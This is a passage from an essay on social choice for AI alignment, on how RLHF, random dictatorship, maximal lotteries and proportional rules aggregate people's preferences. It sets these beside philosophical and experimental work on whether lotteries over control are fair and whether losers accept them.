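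The fourth condition often fails in practice, because the last step of RLHF pushes the model towards high scores. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, this step changes its odds to the labelers' odds raised to some power. The power is higher when the penalty for drifting is weaker. With a power of 1, a 60–40 split among labelers remains a 60–40 split in the model's answers. With a power of 5, the majority's answer appears 88% of the time, and with a power of 10, 98%. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers discard the minority's choices before fitting anything, by replacing the labels for each pair with the majority's choice.

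With more than two possible answers, full optimisation selects the Borda winner, the answer that labelers prefer most often to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose P, Q and R supply labels in proportion to their weights, compare all four policies equally often and choose at random when indifferent. C wins two thirds of its comparisons, and P's favourite wins 58%. The model would therefore choose C every time, and all three would do better than under a weighted draw. But this good result is luck, because such labels, like rankings, don't measure how much anyone values C.

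Pooled labels can contain a lottery, but strong optimisation turns it into a vote. A developer who wants to keep the lottery has to limit the optimisation or deliberately build in a random draw. Halpern and colleagues describe one way to do this, by training several reward models that together reproduce the labelers' disagreements and then sampling from the corresponding language models.

### One model in place of many

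The most literal way to implement random dictatorship would be to train a separate model for each person and pick one at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace this draw. Its answers vary from one occasion to the next, and its impact equals the weighted average of the impacts of everyone's ideal models, so each person's expected outcome is the same as under the draw.

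The condition is that this average lies inside the range of impacts that models can have, not on its edge. If everyone wanted the same answers, for example, the target would be a model that never varied, which would require infinitely large weights. A single model could get arbitrarily close to that target but never reach it.

A lottery between ideal models and a single blended model are thus equally good for everyone, but only because utility is assumed to be linear. If utility were concave, P would prefer a blended model that followed it on half of the queries to an even chance of controlling every answer. So we can't conclude from this result that people should be indifferent between a lottery and a guaranteed share.

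Wojtowicz and colleagues tested some nonlinear utilities. They let the value of each feature rise or fall at a changing rate, so that the tenth extra year of life for a kidney patient could count for less than the first. These utilities predicted choices clearly better than linear ones in only one of their four datasets, and treating them as linear reduced total welfare by at most 4%. But each person's welfare was still a plain average over queries, so the test did not measure whether someone would give up some expected benefit to avoid losing on every query at once.

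Under linear utility, Dana and Eli can still gain from the other source of compromise, which is that they care about different things. If the model always followed Dana on medical questions and Eli on poems, each would gain 2.25 over a coin toss. A random dictatorship would give each an expected gain of zero, whether it drew one dictator for all queries or a new one for each.

### Who loses in the data

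To see how large such losses are with real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of choices:

- which of two patients should get a kidney
- which organisation should receive donated food, according to 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme
- which of two groups should survive in a trolley problem, a dilemma in which someone has to die
- which of two language-model answers is better, according to 2,387 labelers.

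The researchers estimated each person's weights from her own choices, then calculated how much she would gain or lose under different rules. The table compares random dictatorship, in which everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, to the model that has the highest total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice.

| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
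|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

In theory, the loss has no upper limit. Suppose nine people each prefer one answer by 1 and a tenth prefers the other by 10. Always giving the second answer raises total welfare by 0.5 × (10 − 9) = 0.5 compared with a coin toss. A random dictatorship gives the first answer 90% of the time, which lowers the total by 0.4 × (10 − 9) = 0.4 compared with the coin toss. It does worse because its odds depend only on how many people prefer each answer, and the tenth person's preference is stronger than the other nine combined.

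None of the four datasets had this structure. People choosing among kidney patients or food recipients mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered. Still, a loss of between a sixth and two fifths is large. The figures also depend on how the researchers measured strength of feeling, which they inferred from how consistently people chose. Someone who chooses erratically therefore counts for less in the total, even if she cares just as much.

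Some of the 2,387 labelers would be worse off than under a coin toss whether the model maximised total welfare, used pooled training or reproduced a random dictatorship. They were the ones whose preferences ran against the model's overall impact. More decisive choices widened the gap between the best-off and the worst-off under all three rules. Across the four datasets, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly when choices were nearly certain, and pooled training came a distant second.

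A *welfare floor* can protect the losers. The designer maximises total welfare but rules out any model that leaves someone below a set minimum, which works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the language-model data, nobody fell below the minimum, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of this loss. Leaving out any one of them would have made everybody else better off, so the majority has a motive to keep such people out of the labelling pool.

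Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several possible floors, including what each person would expect from a random dictatorship. For Dana and Eli this floor would be zero, and the designer would choose the trade worth 2.25 to each. Using this floor is the closest their framework comes to a negotiated compromise with a lottery as the fallback. But the designer must know how strongly people feel, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

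### Maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the pooled reward with a rule that uses chance openly, the *maximal lottery*. A lottery over answers is maximal if, when one answer is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the first answer as the second.

If one answer beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, a maximal lottery picks it for certain. It picks at random only when there is no such answer. Suppose Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob prefers green to red to blue, and Carla prefers blue to green to red. A majority then prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and the maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

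Developers can approximate maximal lotteries by *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), the resulting model wins at least half the time against any other model that gives a single answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a test on summarising text in which a model trained with one version of the method won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained by RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, maximal lotteries also have about the lowest worst-case distortion possible for any rule that uses only anonymous choices between pairs.

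Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the rule on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial choices between colours. Three fifths of the simulated people preferred blue to red to green, and the rest preferred red to green to blue. RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, and the rival method trained it to answer blue. When the researchers removed green, which nobody ranked first, RLHF switched to blue. With the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, RLHF arbitrarily settled on green, while the rival method gave each colour about a third of the time. These tests confirm the theory in a simple case but don't show how the rule handles open-ended answers.

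Despite its name, a maximal lottery gives a minority no share of control. If P had slightly more than half of the weight, P's favourite would be certain to win, as it would under plurality voting.

### Proportional shares from anonymous choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set out to give each group a chance related to its size. This is difficult with anonymous choices between pairs, because different populations can produce the same data. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But a random dictatorship, which uses the top choice of one person picked at random, would never choose B in the first population and would choose it half the time in the second.

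This doesn't contradict the random-labeler result, which concerns choices between two answers, where a random dictatorship requires only the share of people who prefer each one. When there are more answers, it requires people's first choices, which pairwise data don't always reveal.

Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits on the share of people who rank each answer first. If only 30% of people prefer an answer to some alternative, at most 30% can rank it first. They find the tightest such limit for each answer and give each answer a chance proportional to its limit. In both populations above, every limit is 50%, so each answer gets a one-third chance, and a group with half of the people gets two thirds of its proportional share.

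Applied to P, Q and R, the four rules would give very different chances:

| Rule | P's favourite | Q's favourite | R's favourite | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| RLHF, fully optimised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal lottery, if P has just over half | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional rule of Kim and colleagues | 33% | 20% | 13% | 33% |

The proportional rule is worth 0.57 to P, 0.40 to Q and 0.33 to R, so all three prefer it to the random dictatorship. As with RLHF, this is luck, because the rule ignores how much people value C. It gives C a third of the probability because the data are consistent with many people ranking it first.

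The rule also limits manipulation. A group with a share *w* of the population cannot raise its favourite's chance above (1 + *w*)/2 by lying, so a group of 20% could reach at most 60%. RLHF and maximal lotteries have no such limit. But Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both give every group a positive share and always choose an answer that beats all others by majority vote. They offer developers a setting that moves gradually from the first aim to the second.

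They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With the most proportional setting, the worst-represented group got 49% of its due share, compared with nothing under RLHF or Nash learning. With this setting, however, people preferred the method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, instead of about 78%.

The results for language models were weaker. When the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions about favourite colours, the worst-represented group got 9% of the share it was due. In tests with simulated users, that figure was 14% when users wanted different levels of expertise, compared with 13% for a standard method, and 50% when they wanted different styles, compared with 38%. No rule based on pairwise choices can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its share when there are *M* possible answers, so even the theoretical guarantee is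 small when *M* is large.

### Lotteries that nobody rejects

A developer might instead ask each party what it would accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies stakeholders who must all approve an AI system before its release. Each stakeholder accepts a lottery over the available versions if her expected utility reaches a private minimum, and she answers only yes or no when asked about a lottery. In one example with three stakeholders, each of three versions falls below somebody's minimum, but a lottery with chances of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies everyone. The developer could implement this lottery by sending those shares of users' queries to the three versions.

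The search starts with a proposed lottery. When a stakeholder rejects it, the algorithm mixes a lottery she accepts with one she rejects and narrows down the point at which her answer changes. A few such points determine exactly which lotteries she would accept. The algorithm then proposes a lottery that satisfies everyone whose acceptable lotteries it has determined so far. It stops when all the stakeholders accept or when no lottery can satisfy them all, in which case the developer knows that the menu needs new options.

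Choo and colleagues prove that this works if utilities and minimums come in steps of a known size. They also prove that when stakeholders greatly outnumber versions, a randomised search needs the exact demands of only a small fraction of the stakeholders. Both guarantees concern the number of questions and assume honest answers.

P could gain by lying about its minimum. If each principal's true minimum is its expected utility from the weighted draw, C satisfies P, Q and R. If P claimed a minimum of 0.8, that would rule out choosing C outright. An even chance of C or P's favourite would still meet everyone's stated minimum, and would give P 0.85 and Q and R 0.3 each. If P claimed a minimum above 0.85, no lottery would satisfy everyone, and the search would end without a deal.

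## Is a lottery over control fair to those who lose it?

Under the weighted draw, R has an 80% chance of getting nothing. If R loses, it can't complain that anyone cheated, but it might ask what good its 20% chance did. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether having had a chance of winning is worth anything to those who lose, mostly with examples about medicines and kidneys.

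### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument began with a proof that leaves no room for chances to matter in themselves. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how an impartial observer should rank lotteries that affect several people. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Every person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the observer.
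- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities plus a constant:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

The second assumption implies that a lottery's value to the observer depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages their lists, and the first assumption implies that it also averages their values to the observer. Only a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant preserves averages in this way. Mongin (1994) counts the theorem among Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism, although economists still dispute whether it supports utilitarianism as a moral theory.

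For such an observer, a lottery is worth the average of its possible results, so it can't be worth more than the best of them. If she uses the weights of P, Q and R in the sum, she would choose C. If C were unavailable, she would hand control to P without a draw, because P's favourite is worth 0.5 to her and the draw only 0.38.

### Diamond's objection

*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells an example that the economist Peter Diamond used as an objection in 1967. A government has one unit of an indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Suppose the observer puts a value of 1 on either citizen having it.

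| | Heads | Tails | Value to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A has it | A has it | 1 |
| Toss a coin | A has it | B has it | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |

Harsanyi's observer is indifferent, yet many people think the toss is better because it gives B a chance.

Preferring the toss violates the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. If the observer is indifferent between two options, she must remain indifferent when she mixes each, in the same proportion, with a third. She is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. If she mixes each half and half with "A has it", the first mixture gives the good to A for certain and the second is the coin toss, so she must be indifferent between those too.

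*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) traces the conflict to an even more basic principle, *State Dominance*, under which one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good however the world turns out. The two policies have the same outcome if the coin lands heads and equally good outcomes if it lands tails.

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals but drop independence for society. Instead, they require that a fair toss between two socially equal options be better than either option if people disagree about them, and that a toss with odds of 2 to 1 be as good as one with odds of 1 to 2. With two further conditions, social welfare must be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is the product of the two expected utilities, which is 1 × 0 = 0 if A gets the good and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a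 fair toss. This is the Nash product with equal weights, so a bargaining rule that multiplies gains already ranks the toss above giving the good to A outright, as Diamond wanted.

### Has nature already drawn the lots?

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that artificial lotteries would be unnecessary even if chances had value, because "the great biological lottery produced by nature" has already given people random advantages. Nobody thinks a government should use genetic engineering to reshuffle genes at random, even though this would give everyone the same chance of good ones.

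Epstein and Segal agree that chance has already distributed genes, so a second draw would add nothing. But their theory doesn't settle when to start counting chances, which matters a great deal when the lottery is over power. If the accident of birth counts as a fair draw, a hereditary monarchy gives everyone a fair chance of the throne, and choosing the monarch by lot would be no improvement. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd needs a reason to ignore chances that people had before they could have a claim to anything.

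### Broome on claims

The philosopher John Broome bases fairness on claims. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her, not merely if it would be useful to her. Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) explains that when several people have claims to one indivisible good, Broome recommends a weighted lottery. Since the good can't be shared, each person instead gets a chance of receiving it in proportion to her claim.

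Fairness in this sense isn't the only thing that matters. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. Throwing away a kidney would therefore be fair to two patients who need it, just as leaving the AI system switched off would be fair to P, Q and R.

If the principals' weights measure their claims, dividing computing power by weight is fairer than the draw, because each principal gets a share in proportion to its claim, not just a chance of winning. The fairness of C is harder to judge. If the three utility scales are comparable, C gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 to principals whose claims are in the ratio 5:3:2. P could reasonably call that a little unfair and still choose C, since it expects only 0.5 from the draw.

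Broome also reconciles Diamond's preference with State Dominance by describing the outcomes more fully. "B went without the good after an even chance" is a different outcome from "B went without the good and never had a chance". If the missing chance makes the outcome worse by 0.1, giving the good to A is worth 0.9 and the toss is worth 1, so preferring the toss violates no axiom. But with inventive enough descriptions, almost any preference could satisfy the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description but object that Broome doesn't specify exactly how to redescribe them.

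Their own proposal is that chances are goods with diminishing value, so a half chance of the prize can be worth more than half the prize. If it were worth 0.6 to each citizen, the toss would provide 1.2 in total, while giving the prize outright to one of them would provide only 1. On this view, the figure of 0.2 for R's place in the draw is too low, and R might reject some compromises that it should accept under ordinary expected utility.

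Dislike of risk has the opposite effect. Suppose two people each value an even chance of $100 the same as a certain $25. A planner can give one of them $100 outright or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If she thinks the outright gift is only as good as giving both people $20, the toss is better. If she thinks it is as good as giving both $30, the gift is better, because the toss makes both people bear a risk they dislike. So a planner who respects people's own valuations will prefer the toss only if she minds inequality more than they mind risk.

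### "You had your chance"

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The daughter wins. The son points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat and asks her to toss again, but she tells him that he had his chance.

Critics say that preferences like the mother's lead people to abandon their own plans. Machina's reply, which *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes with approval, is that this criticism assumes *consequentialism* in a technical sense, the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The mother rejects this view because it matters to her that the toss took place. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, add that another toss would undo the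 fairness of the first. If the son alone can demand another toss, his overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and his sister's falls to ¼.

Sticking to the result has a drawback, which Epstein and Segal show with another example. Two people toss a coin for a medical treatment worth 10 to the winner. There are also two units of money to divide. Each person values her first unit at 2 and her second at 1. A planner wants to maximise the product of their utilities.

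| Plan | Each person's expected utility | Product before the toss | Product after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of money each | 7 | 49 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Both units to the loser | 6.5 | 42.25 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

Before the toss, the planner prefers to divide the money equally. If she decides afresh after the toss, she will want to compensate the loser. Epstein and Segal want her to keep to the original plan, which in their model means giving the loser's utility less weight than the winner's from then on.

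Counting a loser's interests for less after the draw may be acceptable when the loser has missed a treat. If R lost a lottery over control, R's interests would count for less just when R had lost any power to defend them.

### What the coin is for

In *Rational Bargaining*, Philipp Peitler doubts that randomness has any value in itself and gives three other explanations for the appeal of a coin toss. First, people may care about the procedure. The loser of a public toss may feel better than someone passed over, and the winner may enjoy the prize more. Second, a toss is the obvious way to break a tie. Third, it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.

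A secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator would remove the first and third attractions. If the two options are equally good, it would also be no better than choosing one directly. Peitler thinks people who imagine such a case will no longer want to give up the axioms for a coin toss. The American Arbitration Association seems to have a similar idea of fairness. It reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases.

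People have long drawn lots to guard against bias. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly to prevent "partiality and oppression".

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, call this the "prophylactic" view of lotteries and contrast it with a "distributive" view, on which an equal chance is itself an equal share of something valuable. The loser did have that chance, even though it does nothing for her wellbeing once it is gone.

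The prophylactic view justifies some draws over control, because P, Q and R would struggle to find an arbitrator whom none of them suspected. It does less to justify giving R a 20% chance. If P has the stronger claim, there is no tie to break, and an unbiased arbitrator could choose P. To defend a weighted draw when a trustworthy arbitrator could decide instead, R needs something like the distributive view or Broome's theory of claims.

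### A gamble that both sides want

Suppose two principals with equal weights can either toss a coin for control or accept a compromise worth 0.45 to each.

| | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Toss, if the first wins | 1 | 0 |
| Toss, if the second wins | 0 | 1 |
| Toss, before anyone knows | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both parties prefer the toss, and their utilities already account for any dislike of risk. Imposing the compromise would lower both parties' expected utility to protect whoever would have lost from a risk that both want to take. Harsanyi's observer, who gives them equal weight, would also choose the toss, because total utility is 1 whoever wins and 0.9 under the compromise.

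Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that unanimity of this kind can be worth very little. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with one of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each.

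Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worst off. If she knew which child would do badly on the second medicine, she would choose the first, whether that child was Adam or Bill. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now. Each child's guardian would prefer the second, but only because neither knows which child will lose.

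The same reasoning favours the compromise over the toss for control if someone who knew who would win the toss would impose the compromise. The compromise would leave the winner 0.55 worse off and the loser 0.45 better off, so each unit of utility must matter at least 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22 times as much when it goes to the loser. Adam and Bill's case requires a ratio of 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33, so rejecting the toss for control takes slightly less concern for the worst off than rejecting the second medicine. If the compromise gave each principal only 0.1, the ratio would have to be 9.

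These ratios compare one principal's utility with the other's, while the case for the toss doesn't depend on such a comparison. The comparison is easy enough for two children who may lose their sight, but two religions or moral theories may have no common scale on which one can be worse off than the other. When the principals are theories in one person's mind, it is also unclear who would be treated unfairly, since a losing theory has no life that can go badly.

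Harsanyi's theorem shows why the disagreement is hard to avoid. An observer who ranks lotteries by expected value and always accepts what everyone prefers beforehand must use fixed weights, so she can't give someone extra weight for being badly off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give up the rule that what everyone prefers beforehand is best. Their argument doesn't apply to one person gambling with her own prospects, because what she would choose with full information depends on how the gamble turns out. And if the distributive view is right, knowing which child would lose doesn't settle the comparison Teresa has to make between two impaired children who never had a chance of anything better and one sighted child and one severely impaired child who had an even chance of perfect sight.

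It also matters whom the decision-maker works for. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for most women in their forties because it judged that screening would, on average, do each woman slightly more harm than good. Screening would still have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent should follow her expected interests, but they think public officials also have a duty to the women who end up worst off. By the same reasoning, a robot owned jointly by two companies could hold the coin toss that both owners want, while an AI system that ran public services would have a reason to refuse.

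The two principals avoid the dilemma if they can hold many small, independent draws instead of one. Each would then almost certainly end up very close to 0.5, which is better than 0.45 by both standards.

### Should larger groups get larger chances?

Philosophers have debated how to choose between groups of unequal size mainly through rescue cases. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one other person. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued for tossing a coin. He reasoned that nobody in the larger group stands to lose more than the one person does, and that nobody experiences the five deaths as a single, larger loss.

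Frances Kamm developed an argument for saving five people in one place rather than one person in another. One of the five balances the single person, and the remaining four should then tip the decision, since otherwise their presence would make no difference. In 2004, Jens Timmermann proposed an "individualist lottery", in which the rescuer draws one of the six names, saves that person and then saves everyone else in the same place.

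| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw one name | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |

Timmermann's lottery is a random dictatorship that draws a name instead of a ballot. Each of the six people has the same one-in-six chance of being drawn, and the five are more likely to survive only because drawing any one of them saves them all. Taurek's defenders can reply that people care about their chance of survival, which only a coin toss between saving the one and saving the five makes equal.

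Another reason to weight chances by number of supporters in a lottery over control is that giving every faction an equal chance rewards splitting. Suppose P, Q and R have five, three and two supporters, and each faction has a one-third chance. R's two supporters could invent a small disagreement and register as two factions, which would raise their combined chance to 50%. If the lottery instead drew one supporter's name at random, they would have a 20% chance however they organised themselves. Taurek didn't have to worry about this because people awaiting rescue can't usually split up to improve their odds.

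Ben Saunders defended weighted lotteries in rescue cases and applied the idea to politics, arguing that democracy doesn't require majority rule. Drawing one ballot at random treats voters as equals because each has the same chance of deciding the outcome. But it also means that a tiny faction with a disastrous aim could win.

### From scarce goods to power

A principal that loses a lottery over control must live under the winner, who may take away things the loser already had. This differs from a lottery for a kidney, in which the losing patient is not made worse off by someone else receiving it.

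Epstein and Segal imagine that transplants have become safe and free, so that when someone's organ fails, the state could pick a random person and force the two to exchange organs. Almost everyone would reject this. Epstein and Segal's explanation is that a natural lottery has already taken place, but a simpler one is that people have a right to their own organs, so the state should not include them in a lottery. A ruler controls some things that are still available to allocate, such as unclaimed resources or new computing power, but also other people's freedom, which is more like an organ that already belongs to someone.

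Broome's theory leads to a similar distinction. If R has a claim to a 20% say in decisions, a 20% chance of control is at least a substitute for it. But if R also has a claim not to be at the mercy of P and Q, the lottery offers no substitute for that, because R would escape their control only by winning, and would then have them at its mercy.

Lotteries are also a second-best method, meant for goods that nobody can share, such as a kidney. But people can often divide power by subject, by territory or into many separate votes. Saunders's argument fits these divided forms best, because someone who loses today's draw has an equal chance in the next one. A single draw for permanent control gives the loser no further chance. People born later get no chance at all, so Machina's mother could not give them her answer that they had already had one.

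The protection against bias does carry over, and it matters more here because a corrupt choice of ruler does more damage than a corrupt choice of patient. A guaranteed floor for the loser could preserve that protection while answering part of the loser's complaint. In the toss against a compromise worth 0.45 to each principal, suppose the winner keeps 0.8 and has to leave the loser with 0.2. Each principal still expects 0.5. To reject the toss, someone would have to think that utility matters more than 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 times as much when it goes to the loser, up from 1.22 without the floor. If the floor is 0.4 and the winner keeps 0.6, the threshold rises to 3.

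## Do people accept the outcome of a lottery?

Accepting a lottery can mean choosing it over other methods, judging it fair, or complying with the result after losing. People can do one of these without the others. A patient might agree that a coin toss for a kidney is fair but still want the doctors to decide, and a principal might choose a lottery and then resist the winner. Compliance matters most for a lottery over control, and it is the hardest to test in a laboratory.

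### Fair draws, biased draws and prior agreement

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, used two bargaining games. In the first, the players want different outcomes, but both prefer either outcome to no agreement. One player makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. In some versions the first player could propose a fair division, and in others a fair random draw. Patterns of acceptance and rejection were similar in both, so people treated a fair draw as an adequate substitute for a fair division.

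A player who accepts a proposed draw does so before knowing the result, so their acceptance doesn't show whether they would comply if they lost. The second game comes closer to testing compliance, because the other player accepts or rejects an offer after a draw has picked it. People accepted a lopsided offer more readily if it came from an unbiased draw than from a biased one.

It is unclear whether a draw between P, Q and R would count as unbiased. R would see a 20% chance as unbiased if it accepts that its weight is 20%, but as rigged if it thinks it deserves a third. A recent experiment gives little reason to expect that getting everyone's consent beforehand would solve this.

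Oechssler (2025), in *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness*, recruited online participants in the UK and assigned each to be Red or Blue. A Red and a Blue could agree to spin a wheel that gave Blue a 75% chance of winning £10 and Red a 25% chance. Otherwise, each player entered a separate lottery with a 25% chance of winning £3. Red could expect £2.50 from the wheel and £0.75 from the separate lottery, so even Red had a good reason to agree to the wheel. After the spin, either player could reject the result, in which case both got £1.

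Some pairs used the wheel only if both players had chosen it, and the experimenters randomly assigned other pairs to it. Reds who lost after choosing the wheel did not reject the result significantly less often than those who had no choice. Making players click on an explicit statement of agreement didn't change this.

Under these rules, a selfish player could agree to the wheel, hope to win and reject the result if she lost, since £1 is better than nothing. Oechssler removed that motive in another version, in which a rejection left both players with nothing. A loser who rejected the result could then only deprive the winner of £10. Again, prior agreement made no significant difference.

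Agreement could still have a modest effect on the rejection rate. The researchers planned for 250 pairs in each version, which they expected to be enough to detect a drop of about 15 percentage points from an assumed rate of 80%. They could easily have missed a drop of only five or ten points.

People sometimes follow a coin toss about their own lives. *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny* (2020) describes an online study by Levitt in which people who were undecided about making some change saw a virtual coin toss. Two and six months later, those whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to have made it. But these people had been unable to decide, and nobody else gained when they followed the coin, whereas a principal that loses control has a clear preference and a rival who benefits from its loss.

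### Equal arguments, but no coin

In *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), Dutch students read about two people who needed intensive care to survive, in a hospital with only one free place. One was a 32-year-old man who had caused the car crash that injured them both. The other was a 69-year-old woman, who had fewer years left to live. Some students judged whether the arguments for saving one of them were stronger. Others chose between saving the man, saving the woman and tossing a coin. Keren and Teigen repeated the comparison with less serious decisions.

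| Decision | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which crash victim gets intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether friends go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

Different students answered the two questions, so the table doesn't show individuals contradicting themselves. Still, the gap is too large to put down to chance in the medical cases, though not in the other two. Students were less willing to toss a coin as the stakes rose, even when the arguments seemed balanced.

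Asking about fairness reduced the reluctance but did not remove it. Ninety students, in two groups, considered the crash victims again. In one group, 76% thought the arguments equally fair, but in the other only 36% thought that tossing a coin was the fairest decision. In a later experiment, students rated the toss at 2.8 out of 10 for fairness and 3.3 for acceptability. Keren and Teigen report that people rejected the coin even when they agreed that both victims should have the same chance. People found the principle of using a random device less repellent than an actual coin. They may therefore respond more favorably to "random selection" in a survey than to the draw itself.

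Reducing how much the loser stood to lose didn't make more people choose a coin toss. In one version, the hospital had a modern unit, which offered an 80% chance of survival, and an old one, which offered 40%. Whoever lost the toss would still have a reasonable chance of living, much as a guaranteed floor would leave a losing principal with something. In this version, 29% chose the coin, compared with 31% when there was only one unit.

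Deadlock made more difference. The share choosing the coin rose from 23% to 48% when the story stressed that the two disagreeing doctors were both very stubborn, and was 40% when a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better method. Principals who have tried and failed to agree are in a similar position, which suggests they would accept a draw more readily as a last resort than as an opening proposal.

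The reluctance extends beyond students. Keren and Teigen cite a 1990s survey in which Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey asked a large representative sample of Swiss people how to choose sites for nuclear waste. Only 26% found a lottery acceptable. More people accepted negotiation, and more also accepted leaving the decision to foreign experts.

### Preferring a contest with the same odds

People seem happier to let chance decide for others than for themselves. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) draw this contrast from earlier research. Participants generally saw lotteries as a fair way to allocate unequal outcomes, and those who had to divide something sometimes drew lots in private. They were much less keen on a lottery when they would be in the draw themselves.

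In *Rituals of reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2025) let participants choose how to decide which half of them would get a reward. They could choose a lottery or a procedure that was just as unpredictable and gave the same chance of success, but wasn't openly random. In the second of two experiments, with 577 US residents and a reward of $2, 78% of one group preferred rock-paper-scissors to the lottery, and 56% of another group preferred a procedure based on time.

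People cared which method was used. Those who chose rock-paper-scissors said they would need an average of $1.41 to switch, about 70% of the reward. The minority who chose the lottery wanted almost as much, $1.39.

Overconfidence explains some of the difference, since 73% expected to win at rock-paper-scissors and only 56% expected to win the lottery. But even among people who thought they would win the lottery and lose at rock-paper-scissors, 63% chose rock-paper-scissors. They apparently wanted to take an active part, even if it didn't improve their chances.

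Satisfying a preference for a contest over a draw with the same odds takes little effort when the contest is rock-paper-scissors. If P, Q and R share that preference, they might prefer a race for control to a draw with identical odds, and a race uses up resources and may be dangerous. They might accept a harmless game with the right odds more readily than a draw.

A principal's position relative to its rivals may matter too. Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020) found in *Sharing or gambling* that people took more risk when they compared unfavourably with another person than when they decided in isolation. When the comparison was favourable, their attitude to risk changed little or not at all. One of the paper's examples is a political leader deciding whether to accept the current division of power with a party rival. A principal offered the smaller part of a compromise might therefore reject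 it in favour of a lottery, even if the same offer would have satisfied it had nobody else got more.

### Second thoughts halfway through a draw

Even people who choose a fair lottery often want to change it once they know part of the result. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a series of experiments with 702 people in San Diego. A lottery with 20 tickets decided which of two poor Kenyan families would receive $10. A computer had already allocated ten of the tickets, and the participant allocated the rest. If the computer had given eight to family A and two to family B, the participant could make the families' chances equal by giving two to A and eight to B. Participants equalized the chances in most of their choices.

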